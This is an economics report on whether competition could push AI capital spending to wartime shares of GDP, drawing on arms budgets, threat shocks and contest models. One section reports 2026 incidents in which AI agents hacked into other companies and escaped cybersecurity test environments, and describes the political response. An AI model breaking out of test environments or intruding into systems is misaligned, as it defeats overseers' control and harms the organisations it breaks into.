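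If the forecasts hold, five American companies will spend about $1.09 trillion on capital investment in 2027, more than the US military spent in 2025.

### What the highest cases have in common

The table puts the cases in order of share. Ukraine is there to show what a fight for survival costs.

| Country | Years | Military share of output, % | Regime | Fighting under way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
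| Ukraine | 2025 | 40 | Democracy under martial law | Yes, invaded |
| Israel | 1975 | 30 | Democracy | No, but a war two years earlier |
| North Korea | 2010s | 20–25, very uncertain | One-party dictatorship | No |
| Germany | 1938 | 17–20 | One-party dictatorship | Only a small force in Spain |
| Soviet Union | 1953 | About 17 | One-party dictatorship | No, after the Korean armistice |
| Soviet Union | Mid-1980s | 15–17, disputed | One-party dictatorship | Yes, in Afghanistan |
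| United States | Fiscal 1953 | 14.2 | Democracy | Yes, in Korea |
| United States | Fiscal 1954 | 13.1 | Democracy | Only in the first four weeks |
| United States | Fiscal 1956–59 | About 10 | Democracy | No |
| Algeria | 2025 | 8.8 | Authoritarian republic | No |
| Russia | 2025 | 7.5 | Authoritarian republic | Yes, in Ukraine |
| Poland | 2025 | 4.5 | Democracy | No |
| United States | 2025 | 3.1 | Democracy | No major war |
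| China | 2025 | 1.7 | One-party dictatorship | No |

Apart from Israel, every country that spent more than 15 percent of its output on arms without a major war had a government that could set wages, allocate materials and ignore voters. People in these countries also consumed a smaller share of output. *NSC 68* estimated that in 1949 consumption took 61 percent of output in the Soviet Union and 80 percent in the United States. Israel could spend that much without a dictatorship because foreign aid paid for much of what it bought.

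Leaders in all of these countries also expected to fight or feared an attack. State control of the economy isn't enough by itself to produce high military spending, since China spends 1.7 percent, and neither is fear of a rival, or Taiwan would spend far more. The pattern is suggestive at best, because there are only a handful of cases and some of the highest figures come from the worst-documented states. Still, no democracy among these cases spent more than about 10 percent for long without fighting a war or dealing with the aftermath of one.

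### How far arms budgets can stand in for AI investment

Taxpayers bear the whole cost of a tank, but investors may fund a data center even when there is no threat, because it can earn enough to repay them. Military budgets therefore probably understate how large a profitable AI boom could become. In 1949 the Soviet Union spent nearly 40 percent of its output on arms and investment of every kind combined, and China's recent investment rate is even higher, so a country at peace can hold consumption down to about 60 percent of output.

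The comparison can also make AI spending on this scale look easier than it would be. The United States could spend 10 percent of GDP on defense year after year because Congress kept voting the money, but investors who lose money on data centers will stop building them. AI capital spending also goes entirely on equipment and buildings, whereas military budgets include pay for soldiers. Even in Truman's request for fiscal 1952, which was unusually heavy on weapons, procurement and construction made up only about 70 percent of the total. Spending 10 percent of GDP on AI would therefore strain factories and builders more than the military budgets of the 1950s did.

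Arms budgets are the best guide to the part of an AI build-up that private investors won't fund. If the US government paid for data centers because it feared China, it would be asking taxpayers for the same kind of sacrifice as Truman and Eisenhower did. Matching the whole defense budget at the height of the Korean War would mean spending 14.2 percent of GDP on AI, on top of existing military spending. Even if all American private fixed investment, about 17 percent of GDP, also went to AI, the total would be about 31 percent, 9 points short of the wartime benchmark.

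## Which threats have moved national budgets

Rivalry alone has rarely made a democracy raise spending sharply. The steepest increases have come after threat shocks, sudden events that convinced leaders or the public that a rival endangered the nation. The shocks that drew the United States into the Second World War raised its military spending by tens of percentage points of GDP. The Soviet satellite Sputnik also alarmed many Americans, but it raised federal spending by less than 1 percentage point of GDP.

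### How to measure a shock

One way to compare shocks is to ask how far spending rose as a share of GDP over the next two or three years, compared with the trend before. That works badly when shocks come close together, as they did in 1940 and 1941. In *Defense News Shocks, 1889* (2016), the economist Valerie Ramey gets around the problem by using what people expected at the time. Ramey searched old magazines and newspapers for forecasts of government spending before and after foreign events, took the difference for each year, and discounted later years at the interest rate on government bonds:

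shock = Σ (new forecast − old forecast for year t) / (1 + i)ᵗ

After Sputnik, forecasts of military spending rose by $0.6 billion for the fiscal year then under way and by $2 billion, $3.5 billion and $5 billion for the three years after it. At an interest rate of 3.7 percent, those increases had a present value of $10.3 billion.

The last column below compares Ramey's estimates with GDP in the fiscal year of the news. Most of the GDP figures come from *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables*.

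| News | Quarter | Change in expected spending, $ billion | % of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany invades Poland | Q3 1939 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| France falls | Q2 1940 | 31.6 | 33 |
| Congress passes Lend-Lease | Q1 1941 | 7.0 | 6 |
| Germany conquers the Balkans | Q2 1941 | 44.3 | 39 |
| The United States enters the war | Q4 1941 | 97.0 | 67 |
| Sputnik | Q4 1957 | 10.3 | 2 |
| Kennedy announces the Moon programme | Q2 1961 | 31.1 | 6 |

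These figures are totals over several years, so a shock of 33 percent of GDP doesn't mean that spending rose by that much in any one year. Most of the estimates cover up to four years ahead, but the one for the Moon programme covers ten.

### The fall of France

American rearmament began in earnest a year and a half before anyone attacked the United States. The outbreak of war in Europe in September 1939 had little effect on the budget, presumably because Americans expected Britain and France to hold Germany back. In May and June 1940, Germany defeated France in six weeks. By the middle of June, planned defense spending for the next fiscal year had risen from $2 billion to more than $5 billion, and Business Week was predicting $10 billion a year after that. (Ramey's $31.6 billion is somewhat high, because it subtracts the old $2 billion only in the first year. Subtracting it in every year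 would give about $26 billion.)

President Roosevelt told Congress that the war in Europe had shown the value of speed, and that it was dangerous to wait for a war to begin before ordering armies to be fully equipped and trained. This was even more true of navies, since a battleship or aircraft carrier could take over three years to build. In July 1940, Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorized expanding the fleet by about 70 percent. It introduced the country's first peacetime draft in September and approved Lend-Lease in March 1941, with $7 billion for supplies to Britain. According to Keith (2001), in *Initial Federal Budget Response to the 1941 Attack on Pearl Harbor*, the defense program, meaning everything the government had appropriated or committed to buy, grew from $29 billion in January 1941 to about $75 billion a year later.

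Actual spending followed more slowly. Defense outlays rose from $1.7 billion in fiscal 1940 to $6.4 billion in fiscal 1941, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Government—Outlays and Debt*. But by December 1941, judging by figures in TIME, the government was spending about $2 billion a month on arms, an annual rate of around 16 percent of GDP, compared with 1.7 percent in fiscal 1940. Pearl Harbor can explain very little of the December figure, because factories can't change their output much in three weeks.

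The race argument's best historical example is the American military build-up that began after another country's defeat. Military spending rose by about 15 points of GDP in 18 months, despite considerable resistance. *World War II Mobilization 1939-1943* describes a conservative Congress, business leaders who feared government control, and a public increasingly opposed to joining the war. The parallel with an AI race is limited, however, because by the autumn of 1941 German submarines were attacking American ships, and the economy still had idle capacity to draw on.

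### What Pearl Harbor changed

The Japanese attack on 7 December 1941 killed about 2,400 Americans. US defense outlays had been rising by about 10 percentage points of GDP a year since the fall of France, and in the year after the attack they rose by about 21 points. This estimate uses the average for fiscal 1943, 37 percent of GDP, as the level at the end of 1942, the midpoint of that fiscal year. TIME reported that the government cleared $11.7 billion of defense contracts in January 1942, as much as in the previous four months combined.

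Keith found that the two defense spending acts passed later in December 1941 were fairly small and weren't a planned response to Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt's first real budget response came on 5 January 1942, when he requested an initial $13.6 billion. The government had plans and contracts in place before the attack, and in January it still had $24 billion from the existing programme that it hadn't committed to particular purchases.

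It's hard to say how much of the later spending was due to the attack on Pearl Harbor, because expected military spending had already been rising quickly that autumn. In October, Washington officials were seriously discussing $50 billion a year. Ramey's estimate for the last quarter of 1941 is based on a $101 billion increase in expected spending since August, before discounting, and $78 billion of that had already appeared in the October discussions. On this evidence, the attack accounted for only about a quarter of the increase.

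Business Week's own forecast suggests a larger effect. On 29 November it expected defense output of $28 billion in 1942 and at least $42 billion in 1943. The government spent $51 billion and $84 billion in those years, about twice as much, although higher prices account for some of the difference. Even the November forecast would have put 40 percent of national income into defense by 1943, or nearer to 30 percent of GDP, which is a broader total. The actual share was 43 percent of GDP. By this comparison, the attack and the fighting that followed added something like 13 percentage points to a build-up that was already enormous.

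Pearl Harbor also changed how much the government could demand. In April 1941, officials planned to cut the next year's car production by 20 percent. By March 1942, factories had stopped making civilian cars. The First War Powers Act, passed eleven days after the attack, let the president reorganize government agencies, and in January the new War Production Board took charge of industry. The same month, Business Week wrote that civilian rationing had become unavoidable, though it had been almost inconceivable when France fell.

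Opposition to the war collapsed within a day of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Congress declared war on Japan with only one dissenting vote and pledged "all of the resources of the country" to winning. The fall of France had persuaded Americans to pay for a large military, but only an attack made them accept almost any sacrifice the government asked for.

### From Sputnik to the Moon

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Its rocket showed that Soviet missiles might soon be able to reach American cities. President Dwight Eisenhower said the satellite didn't raise his apprehensions "one iota". Most people were excited at first, not scared, according to Roger Launius, a former NASA chief historian quoted in Popular Science. Alarm grew over the following weeks as politicians and newspapers argued that the United States had fallen behind.

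The U.S. military budget was slow to rise after Sputnik, and it rose only modestly. In mid-October 1957 the administration was still holding military spending at $38 billion a year, but in November Eisenhower committed to an increase. The Gaither committee, an official panel, called for about $44 billion a year by 1960. Military spending came to $41.2 billion in fiscal 1960 and about $43 billion in fiscal 1961, close to what forecasters had expected after the launch. But the economy grew faster, so defense outlays fell from 10.1 percent of GDP in fiscal 1957 to 9.4 percent in fiscal 1961, according to *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*.

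Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act and the Space Act in 1958. The education act provided $1 billion over four years, mainly for science and mathematics education, according to Info Nexus' *The Space Race*. That was about 0.05 percent of GDP a year. The Space Act created NASA, which opened on 1 October 1958 and took over an existing research agency with 8,000 employees. NASA's budget reached $744 million in 1961, or 0.14 percent of GDP. Sputnik therefore had a very small effect on the national budget in the first three or four years.

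The large sums came after a second Soviet success. In April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and six weeks later President John F. Kennedy proposed landing an American on the Moon. A ten-year, $35 billion space programme then moved "swiftly and almost casually" through Congress, as Business Week put it, and virtually nobody questioned the cost.

NASA's spending peaked in the mid-1960s at about 0.8 percent of GDP (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). That is twice Aschenbrenner's figure for the Apollo program, mostly because it covers all of NASA's work. The agency devoted about two-thirds of its $5 billion budget for 1966 to human spaceflight (Survey of Current Business, *Launching New Technologies and Social Programs*). Defense spending fell to 7.4 percent of GDP in fiscal 1965. Defense and space together took a smaller share of the economy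 than when Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing, so the space race didn't require Americans to give up a larger share of their output.

### Danger and deaths are not enough

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States much closer to nuclear war than Sputnik had. But Business Week expected only a minor effect on federal spending, and Ramey recorded no shock for that quarter. The Berlin crisis of 1961, when the Soviet Union threatened Western access to the city, raised expected spending by only $3.5 billion, and $1 billion of that disappeared when tensions eased. The military already had most of what it would need in such a crisis, and the danger passed before a long build-up could have helped.

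The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, more than Pearl Harbor. Defense spending, which had been steady at 3.0 percent of GDP since 1999, rose to an estimated 4.0 percent in fiscal 2004, when American troops were fighting in both Afghanistan and Iraq. An increase of one percentage point in three years is large by recent standards, but it is only about a twentieth of the increase in the single year after Pearl Harbor. Al-Qaeda had no fleet or tank factories for the United States to outproduce, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq cost far less than fighting Germany and Japan.

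### The DeepSeek shock

The Chinese company DeepSeek caused the best-known shock of the AI race so far when it released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 worked through problems step by step and came close to the best American models of that kind, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek said it had spent only $5.6 million on development, according to Fortune (2025), but that figure covered just the final training run of the model R1 was based on.

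On 26 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). The next day Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost 17 percent of its market value, or $593 billion. That was the largest one-day loss in Wall Street history, according to MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US*. The shares rose almost 9 percent the day after.

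Whereas Sputnik had suggested that the United States was spending too little, DeepSeek's low costs suggested that American companies might be spending too much, so investors sold chip shares. According to Sherwood News, people began asking whether technology companies needed such expensive data centers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagreed, citing the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises.

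The companies kept spending. Meta planned capital expenditure of $60–65 billion for 2025, up from $39 billion in 2024, but had announced this three days before the crash. The newsletter Asymmetric Investing pointed out that Meta was already spending at an annual rate of $59 billion by the end of 2024, so the plan implied little growth from that rate.

The five largest companies' total capex gives an upper limit on DeepSeek's effect in 2025. That total grew by 51 percent in 2024, and the same growth in 2025 would have brought it to about $341 billion. It actually reached $381 billion. The extra $40 billion was a little over 0.1 percent of US GDP, and strong demand for AI could explain all of it. Forecast spending for 2026 is about $240 billion above the old trend, or 0.8 percent of GDP, but so much had changed by then that it would be hard to credit DeepSeek with the difference.

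The US government didn't respond to R1 with an emergency program. Donald Trump had announced Stargate, a private plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers, the week before the crash in AI stocks. In April 2025 the government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but it reversed the decision in July. By May 2026, Congress had not funded a national AI project on anything like a wartime scale. A year after R1's release, Siegler called it a "Sputnik Moment" that "sputtered" in *DeepSought*. The comparison is more accurate for budgets than that suggests, because the original Sputnik also had little effect on federal spending in its first year.

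### When AI models broke into companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rowe (2026), in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*, reported that OpenAI expected such attacks to become more common as models improved. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins that month. At both companies, AI agents had escaped from cybersecurity test environments, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. By late August, models from at least three firms had done something similar.

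These events alarmed politicians, but the proposals that followed were for restraint:

- The day after Rowe's report, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- In August, House Democrats questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins.
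- AI labs and security firms began to reconsider how they test advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).
- In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several more incidents, as Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026) relates.
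- Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, urged Congress to examine the failures with a view to regulation.

None of these was a proposal to spend more on the race. The break-ins didn't noticeably reduce investment either, since in October the largest companies were still signalling higher capital spending for 2027. A pause in training doesn't cancel data centers that a company ordered a year or two earlier. It's also too soon to judge by a measure that looks two or three years ahead, and further attacks could well lead companies and governments to spend more on cybersecurity.

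American companies had built the models behind the break-ins, so the incidents didn't set one nation against another. The obvious remedies were safer tests and stricter rules, which cost little compared with data centers. Supporters of the race argument could reply that Washington would have reacted very differently if a Chinese model had done the same thing. That's plausible, but it means the effect of an AI incident depends heavily on whom people blame.

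### What separated the large shocks from the small ones

The last column shows the change in the relevant spending, in points of GDP.

| Shock | Deaths | Opponent | What money could buy | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of France | No Americans | Germany | Ships, aircraft, an army | +15 in 18 months |
| Pearl Harbor | About 2,400 | Japan, then Germany too | The same, much faster | +21 in a year |
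| Sputnik | None | Soviet Union | Missiles, satellites, education | Defense −0.7 and NASA +0.1 by fiscal 1961 |
| 11 September | Nearly 3,000 | Al-Qaeda | Two wars, security | Defense +1.0 in three years |
| DeepSeek | None | A Chinese company | More chips, if they were needed | At most +0.1 above trend in 2025 |
| 2026 break-ins | None | None | Safer testing | No clear change so far |

Deaths don't explain well how much a threat moves a national budget. The fall of France killed no Americans, yet it moved the US budget far more than the 11 September attacks did. Deaths seem to matter more for public consent. After Pearl Harbor, Americans accepted rationing and controls they had resisted before.

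All the large spending increases involved a clear enemy, but so did several small ones. The enemy's size seems to matter more. Germany had a huge arms industry, and the United States could match it only by building one of its own. Building ships and aircraft could absorb tens of percent of GDP, whereas a space programme or a campaign against terrorists could not.

Existing plans affected how quickly spending rose. When Japan attacked, officials already had a "victory program" that would cost $150 billion, and NSC 68 was likewise ready when the Korean War began. But leaders also had to want the plan. After Sputnik, Eisenhower spent less than the Gaither committee proposed, whereas Kennedy chose an expensive response to a Soviet success that posed no new military danger.

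A government or AI company could spend trillions of dollars on compute, just as governments can on ships and aircraft, which favours the race argument. But a government could respond forcefully without spending trillions. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American AI chips in one organization would put the largest training runs about a year ahead of schedule. Adding investment on the scale of NASA's peak, 0.8 percent of GDP, could put them around two years ahead. In 2026, that share of GDP is about $250 billion, a third of what the five largest companies are already spending. A president could therefore fund an AI version of Apollo with far less than a wartime budget.

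These comparisons rest on a few American cases, most of them famous because of what happened afterwards. The four conditions occurred together only in 1941, so we can't tell from history how much each one contributed. The two largest shocks also led into a world war, and much of the later spending paid for the fighting. Ramey reduces the problem of hindsight by using forecasts from the time, and includes crises that few people now remember, but the method required many judgment calls about conflicting reports.

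If a Chinese AI system killed thousands of Americans, the country would have both mass deaths and a clear enemy, but many people would regard the killings as an act of war. A rival using AI to defeat a third country quickly would be a closer parallel to the fall of France. That might raise American government spending by many points of GDP before any American troops fought, but it would still be a war.

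## Whether firms overspend when they expect one winner

A company will spend heavily on AI, even without a foreign threat, if it expects the leader to take most of the profit and sees its rivals spending to become the leader. Each dollar it spends raises its own chance of winning, partly by lowering its rivals' chances. An investor who owned all the companies would spend less, because moving the prize from one company to another would gain them nothing.

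### A contest for one prize

Economists often study this kind of rivalry with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980 to analyse lobbying. Suppose n equal companies compete for a prize worth V. Company i spends xᵢ, which it never gets back, and wins with probability

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent r measures the contest's decisiveness, meaning how much extra spending improves a company's odds. If one of two companies spends twice as much as the other, its odds of winning are 2ʳ to 1. The odds are even when r is 0, two to one when r is 1, and four to one when r is 2.

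Each company keeps spending until another dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. When all the companies are equal, each spends r(n − 1)V/n², so together they spend

X = r(n − 1)V / n

This result holds when r is above zero and no greater than n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and 1.25 for five. At that limit, the companies together spend the whole value of the prize and expect no profit. Above it, they would lose money on average if they all followed the formula, so they have to randomize their spending. In the extreme case, the biggest spender always wins. Two rivals then spend V between them on average, but they can spend almost twice as much in a single contest.

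With two rivals and r = 1, total spending is half the prize. Together they would spend $12.6 trillion, 40 percent of US GDP in 2026, if the prize were worth about $25 trillion. The table shows how large the prize would have to be for them to spend that much in other cases.

| Decisiveness (r) | Prize needed with two rivals, $ trillion | Prize needed with five rivals, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 101 | 63 |
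| 0.5 | 50 | 32 |
| 1 | 25 | 16 |
| Upper limit (2 or 1.25) | 12.6 | 12.6 |

A prize of $25 trillion is large but not absurd. At a 10 percent rate of return, it equals a profit of $2.5 trillion a year forever, while white-collar wages worldwide total tens of trillions a year. But it would justify only one year of wartime-level spending. Three years would require a prize of $76 trillion. Goldman Sachs' central estimate of the extra capital revenue from AI in the United States, $8 trillion, would justify spending $4 trillion over the whole race between two rivals, or $6.4 trillion between five. The five largest spenders will have spent about $2.5 trillion between 2024 and 2027.

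Contest theory therefore allows wartime levels of spending if companies expect a big enough prize, but it assumes that they can pay. If every company's budget is smaller than the amount the formula gives, each spends its whole budget, and a larger prize doesn't increase spending. The five companies may be close to that limit. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that their capex will pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Once it does, further spending also depends on whether lenders and shareholders believe in the prize.

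### What a company loses by coming second

For an established company, the prize is the difference between winning and losing, which includes any existing business that a rival's AI could destroy. Suppose two companies compete for new profits worth $8 trillion, and each also has a business worth $4 trillion that it would lose if the other won. Each has $12 trillion at stake. With r = 1, they spend $6 trillion between them, instead of the $4 trillion they would spend if only the new profits were at stake. With r = 2, they spend $12 trillion to win $8 trillion of new profits. Both companies expect to end up poorer than if AI had never appeared, but neither can do better by dropping out.

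Some executives have described their choice in similar terms. On an earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, said the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Alphabet's capital spending was $53 billion that year, and the company forecasts about $180 billion for 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that investing too little was the greater risk. He said that if superintelligence arrived in three years and Meta had planned for five, the company would be unprepared for what he considers the most important new technology.

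R&D World, a trade publication, gives the same reasoning for chief executives generally: a company that holds back while its rivals invest can fall behind on capacity, talent and customers. Sarah Myers West, a critic of the industry who co-leads the AI Now Institute, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that the companies' turn to debt was a strategic choice. Her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* attributes it to a concentrated market and a perceived race to build AGI.

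These statements are only moderate evidence, because executives who are spending heavily have good reason to call it prudent. Pichai also said that Alphabet could use the infrastructure for other things if it built too much, a reason that has little to do with racing. In the contest model, companies spend more when they can recover some of the money. If they can recover half, each dollar they spend costs them 50 cents, and total spending doubles.

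Recovering the money would be harder if every company had overbuilt at once. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, models what happens when companies have to sell specialized AI hardware in a bust. In the model, prices collapse, and losses grow with the companies' debts. Alphabet and Meta could survive a large mistake because their advertising businesses are very profitable. Amodei, whose company has no such profits to fall back on, was unwilling to order $1 trillion of compute a year based on a forecast.

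### When a race leads to too much investment

In Tullock's model, the prize exists whether or not anyone spends, but companies have to build advanced AI before anyone can profit from it, and spending more may bring it sooner. Economists developed models of patent races around 1980 to study this kind of situation.

Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) assumes that each company pays for its research at the start. A larger investment makes an early breakthrough more likely, and the first company to succeed gets the whole reward. As more rivals enter, each company invests less because its own chance of winning is smaller, but the breakthrough still tends to come sooner. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde instead assumed that companies pay as they go until one wins, and found that, contrary to Loury's result, each company spends more when it has more rivals. AI development has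 both kinds of cost, since companies pay for data centers in advance and for researchers and electricity as they go.

In both models, a given number of rivals invests more than is best for society, because each company counts the whole reward as its gain even though a rival would have made the same breakthrough a little later. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz found in *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (1980) that competitors can spend too much in total and still make too little progress, because they duplicate each other's work.

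Whether firms overspend depends on how much of the benefit the winner keeps. Suppose a lab can win $10 trillion by developing AGI one year before its rival. If AGI is worth the same $10 trillion to society, getting it a year early is worth only about $0.9 trillion at a 10 percent discount rate, yet the lab would pay up to $10 trillion to win. If AGI is worth more than $110 trillion to society, the extra year is worth more than the lab's prize, and the lab may invest too little. In that case the lab keeps less than a tenth of the benefit, which would not be unusual. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948.

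Studies of AI disagree in the same way. *The AI investment race* puts investment at around 1.5 times the efficient level, and around three times when customers respond less to lower prices. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that companies racing to develop better models invest too little. It estimates that the business a new model takes from rivals is worth only about three quarters of the benefit customers get beyond what they pay. That result doesn't cover building data centers, and it holds the companies' strategies fixed.

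How much of the spending is due to the race matters more here than whether it is wasteful. If the BIS estimates are right and the efficient level is close to what companies would spend without a race, competition accounts for between a third and two-thirds of capex in 2026, or 0.8 to 1.6 percent of GDP. Spending would have to rise to about 17 times its 2026 level to reach the wartime share, and racing seems to have multiplied it by three at most. Unless competition becomes much fiercer, most of the increase would have to come from a bigger expected prize.

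*The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, in the BIS's modelling, the industry's total payoff after investment costs also shrinks as competition raises capital spending, and could become negative if returns disappoint. Companies might accept that for a while to defend their position in the race, but their investors have no such position to defend. The BIS warns that disappointing returns could lead investors to withdraw funding suddenly, turning the boom into a long investment bust.

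A race could also change how much companies spend on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that, in its model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner but can either raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. In Tullock's model, by contrast, more money only improves a company's odds of winning.

### How much of a lead money can buy

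Measuring r for AI is hard, but two pieces of evidence from December 2026 suggest that spending may be less decisive than the companies' budgets imply.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. If better methods matter more than bigger training runs, a company with good ideas can beat one with more chips, and r is low. At r = 0.5, a company that spends twice as much as its only rival has just a 59 percent chance of winning.

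But researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Dylan Patel estimates that labs have used about half of theirs for experiments. So r could be low for the size of a single training run but considerably higher for a company's total supply of chips.

Capex is a poor guide to which company has the best model. Amazon has spent more than any of the other four companies every year since 2022, but a large part of what it builds is for cloud customers, including Anthropic. A company can therefore lead without owning the data centers, and much of the industry's capex goes toward serving customers rather than gaining a lead in research.

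The other evidence is how quickly followers catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The leading labs also have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead is probably longer.

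A short lead mainly reduces the prize. If a lead lasts three months, winning is worth roughly three months' profit, or $250 billion in a market that earns $1 trillion a year. Two rivals with r = 1 would together spend half of that prize each quarter, or $500 billion a year. They would spend $12.6 trillion a year only if the market earned about $25 trillion a year, which is more than a fifth of world output.

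If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months is enough once AI automates AI research, the winner's prize would still be large. A lead could also be worth more to a government than to a company, so Washington could rationally pay for one that would be worth little to Microsoft. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because frontier models, compute and talent help determine global power. It also notes that open models keep closing the gap within months, which makes capable AI accessible to other countries.

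### How the railroad and telecom booms ended

Companies and their investors have overbuilt in earlier races. Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, compares the AI build-out with several of them. In his September 2026 projection, he assumes that the United States completes 183 gigawatts of data-center capacity by 2032, at a cost of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, which includes early work on later projects. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* reports his latest averages for railroads and telecoms. His March draft gave rather different averages.

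| Boom | Average investment, % of GDP a year (September draft) | Average investment, % of GDP a year (March draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.24 (1870–1890) | 2.4 (1865–1890) |
| Telecom and fiber, 1996–2003 | 1.10 | 0.8 |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.63 | 2.8 |

On the September figures, AI would take about 1.6 times as large a share of the economy as railroads did and more than three times as large a share as telecoms. Van Nieuwerburgh cautions that he assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railroad average may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure is a projection, and it rose by almost a third in six months. All of these figures are averages over good and bad years, so spending at the height of each boom took a larger share.

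The railroad average includes the crash of 1873, when Jay Cooke's bank failed, more than 100 railroads went bankrupt, and a five-year depression began (Tiarsmith, 2026, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*). Building later resumed, and the American network roughly tripled in length between 1870 and 1890. Investors in the 1870s were right that the country needed many more railroads, but those who had borrowed too much too soon still failed.

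The telecom boom was smaller and ended faster. Publicly traded American telecom companies increased their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. They laid so much fiber that only 2.7 percent of it was in use when the sector crashed in 2002. Internet traffic kept growing, and later companies used much of the spare capacity, but many of the original owners had already failed.

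The BIS compares AI with the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s and the dot-com boom, and says such booms ended with falling investment and a recession. Lenders and shareholders can end a private race whenever they lose confidence, even if the technology later turns out to be valuable.

### Explaining the spending without a race

Wachter and Wachter explain the same capex as an ordinary response to better technology. They assume companies invest until the last dollar of AI capital just covers its cost, a 15 percent return plus 25 percent a year for depreciation. In their model, companies buy more data centers because each one has become more productive, and no company spends money to stop a rival from winning.

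The calculation starts from the $155 billion that the five companies invested in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, they had $620 billion of capital. In the model, the amount of capital that companies want rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity is multiplied by m, they buy the extra capital in the first year and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. Their total spending from 2024 to 2027, $2,452 billion, must therefore equal

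620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m]

which gives m ≈ 2.7, a 170 percent rise in AI-sector productivity. In practice the companies increased their spending gradually. Allowing for that raises the result to between 3.4 and 5.0, according to Wachter and Wachter's slides, and including the smaller AI companies would raise it further.

Managers seem to expect the gain of 2.7, but Wachter and Wachter list three ways they could be wrong. The companies could be caught up in a bubble, AI progress could slow down, or, as in a race, each company could be investing sensibly given what the others are doing while the industry as a whole builds too much. They therefore treat 2.7 as an upper bound on the true gain, and say that if the productivity boom doesn't come, this will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

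The two explanations can both be partly true. The same formula gives a productivity gain of about 1.9-fold if racing has made capex 1.5 times as high as it would otherwise be, but only about 1.2-fold if racing has tripled it. These estimates are rough because they combine different benchmarks. The BIS compares actual spending with what would be best for society, while the Wachters ask what a profit-seeking industry would choose.

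In the Wachters' model, AI investment could become very large even without a race. In their most extreme scenario, two more productivity booms of the same size occur by 2030, and the industry then invests about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly 10 percent of US GDP in 2026. If racing tripled that, investment would be about 30 percent of 2026 GDP, but a smaller share of the larger economy that the scenario assumes.

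### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Sales are the most obvious test. Under the Wachters' assumptions, the five companies will have about $2.2 trillion of capital at the end of 2027, which will have to earn around $860 billion a year after running costs. Earning that much would support the productivity explanation. If the capital earns far less and the companies keep expanding anyway, they are probably racing or mistaken.

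So far AI investment has grown much faster than sales. The investor and author Edward Conard cites an Allianz Research estimate that puts the growth gap at nearly 46 percent, compared with 32 percent in the telecom bust of 2001. A gap is normal early in any build-up, because companies pay for data centers before they can rent them out. A gap that lasted after the new data centers opened would be more worrying.

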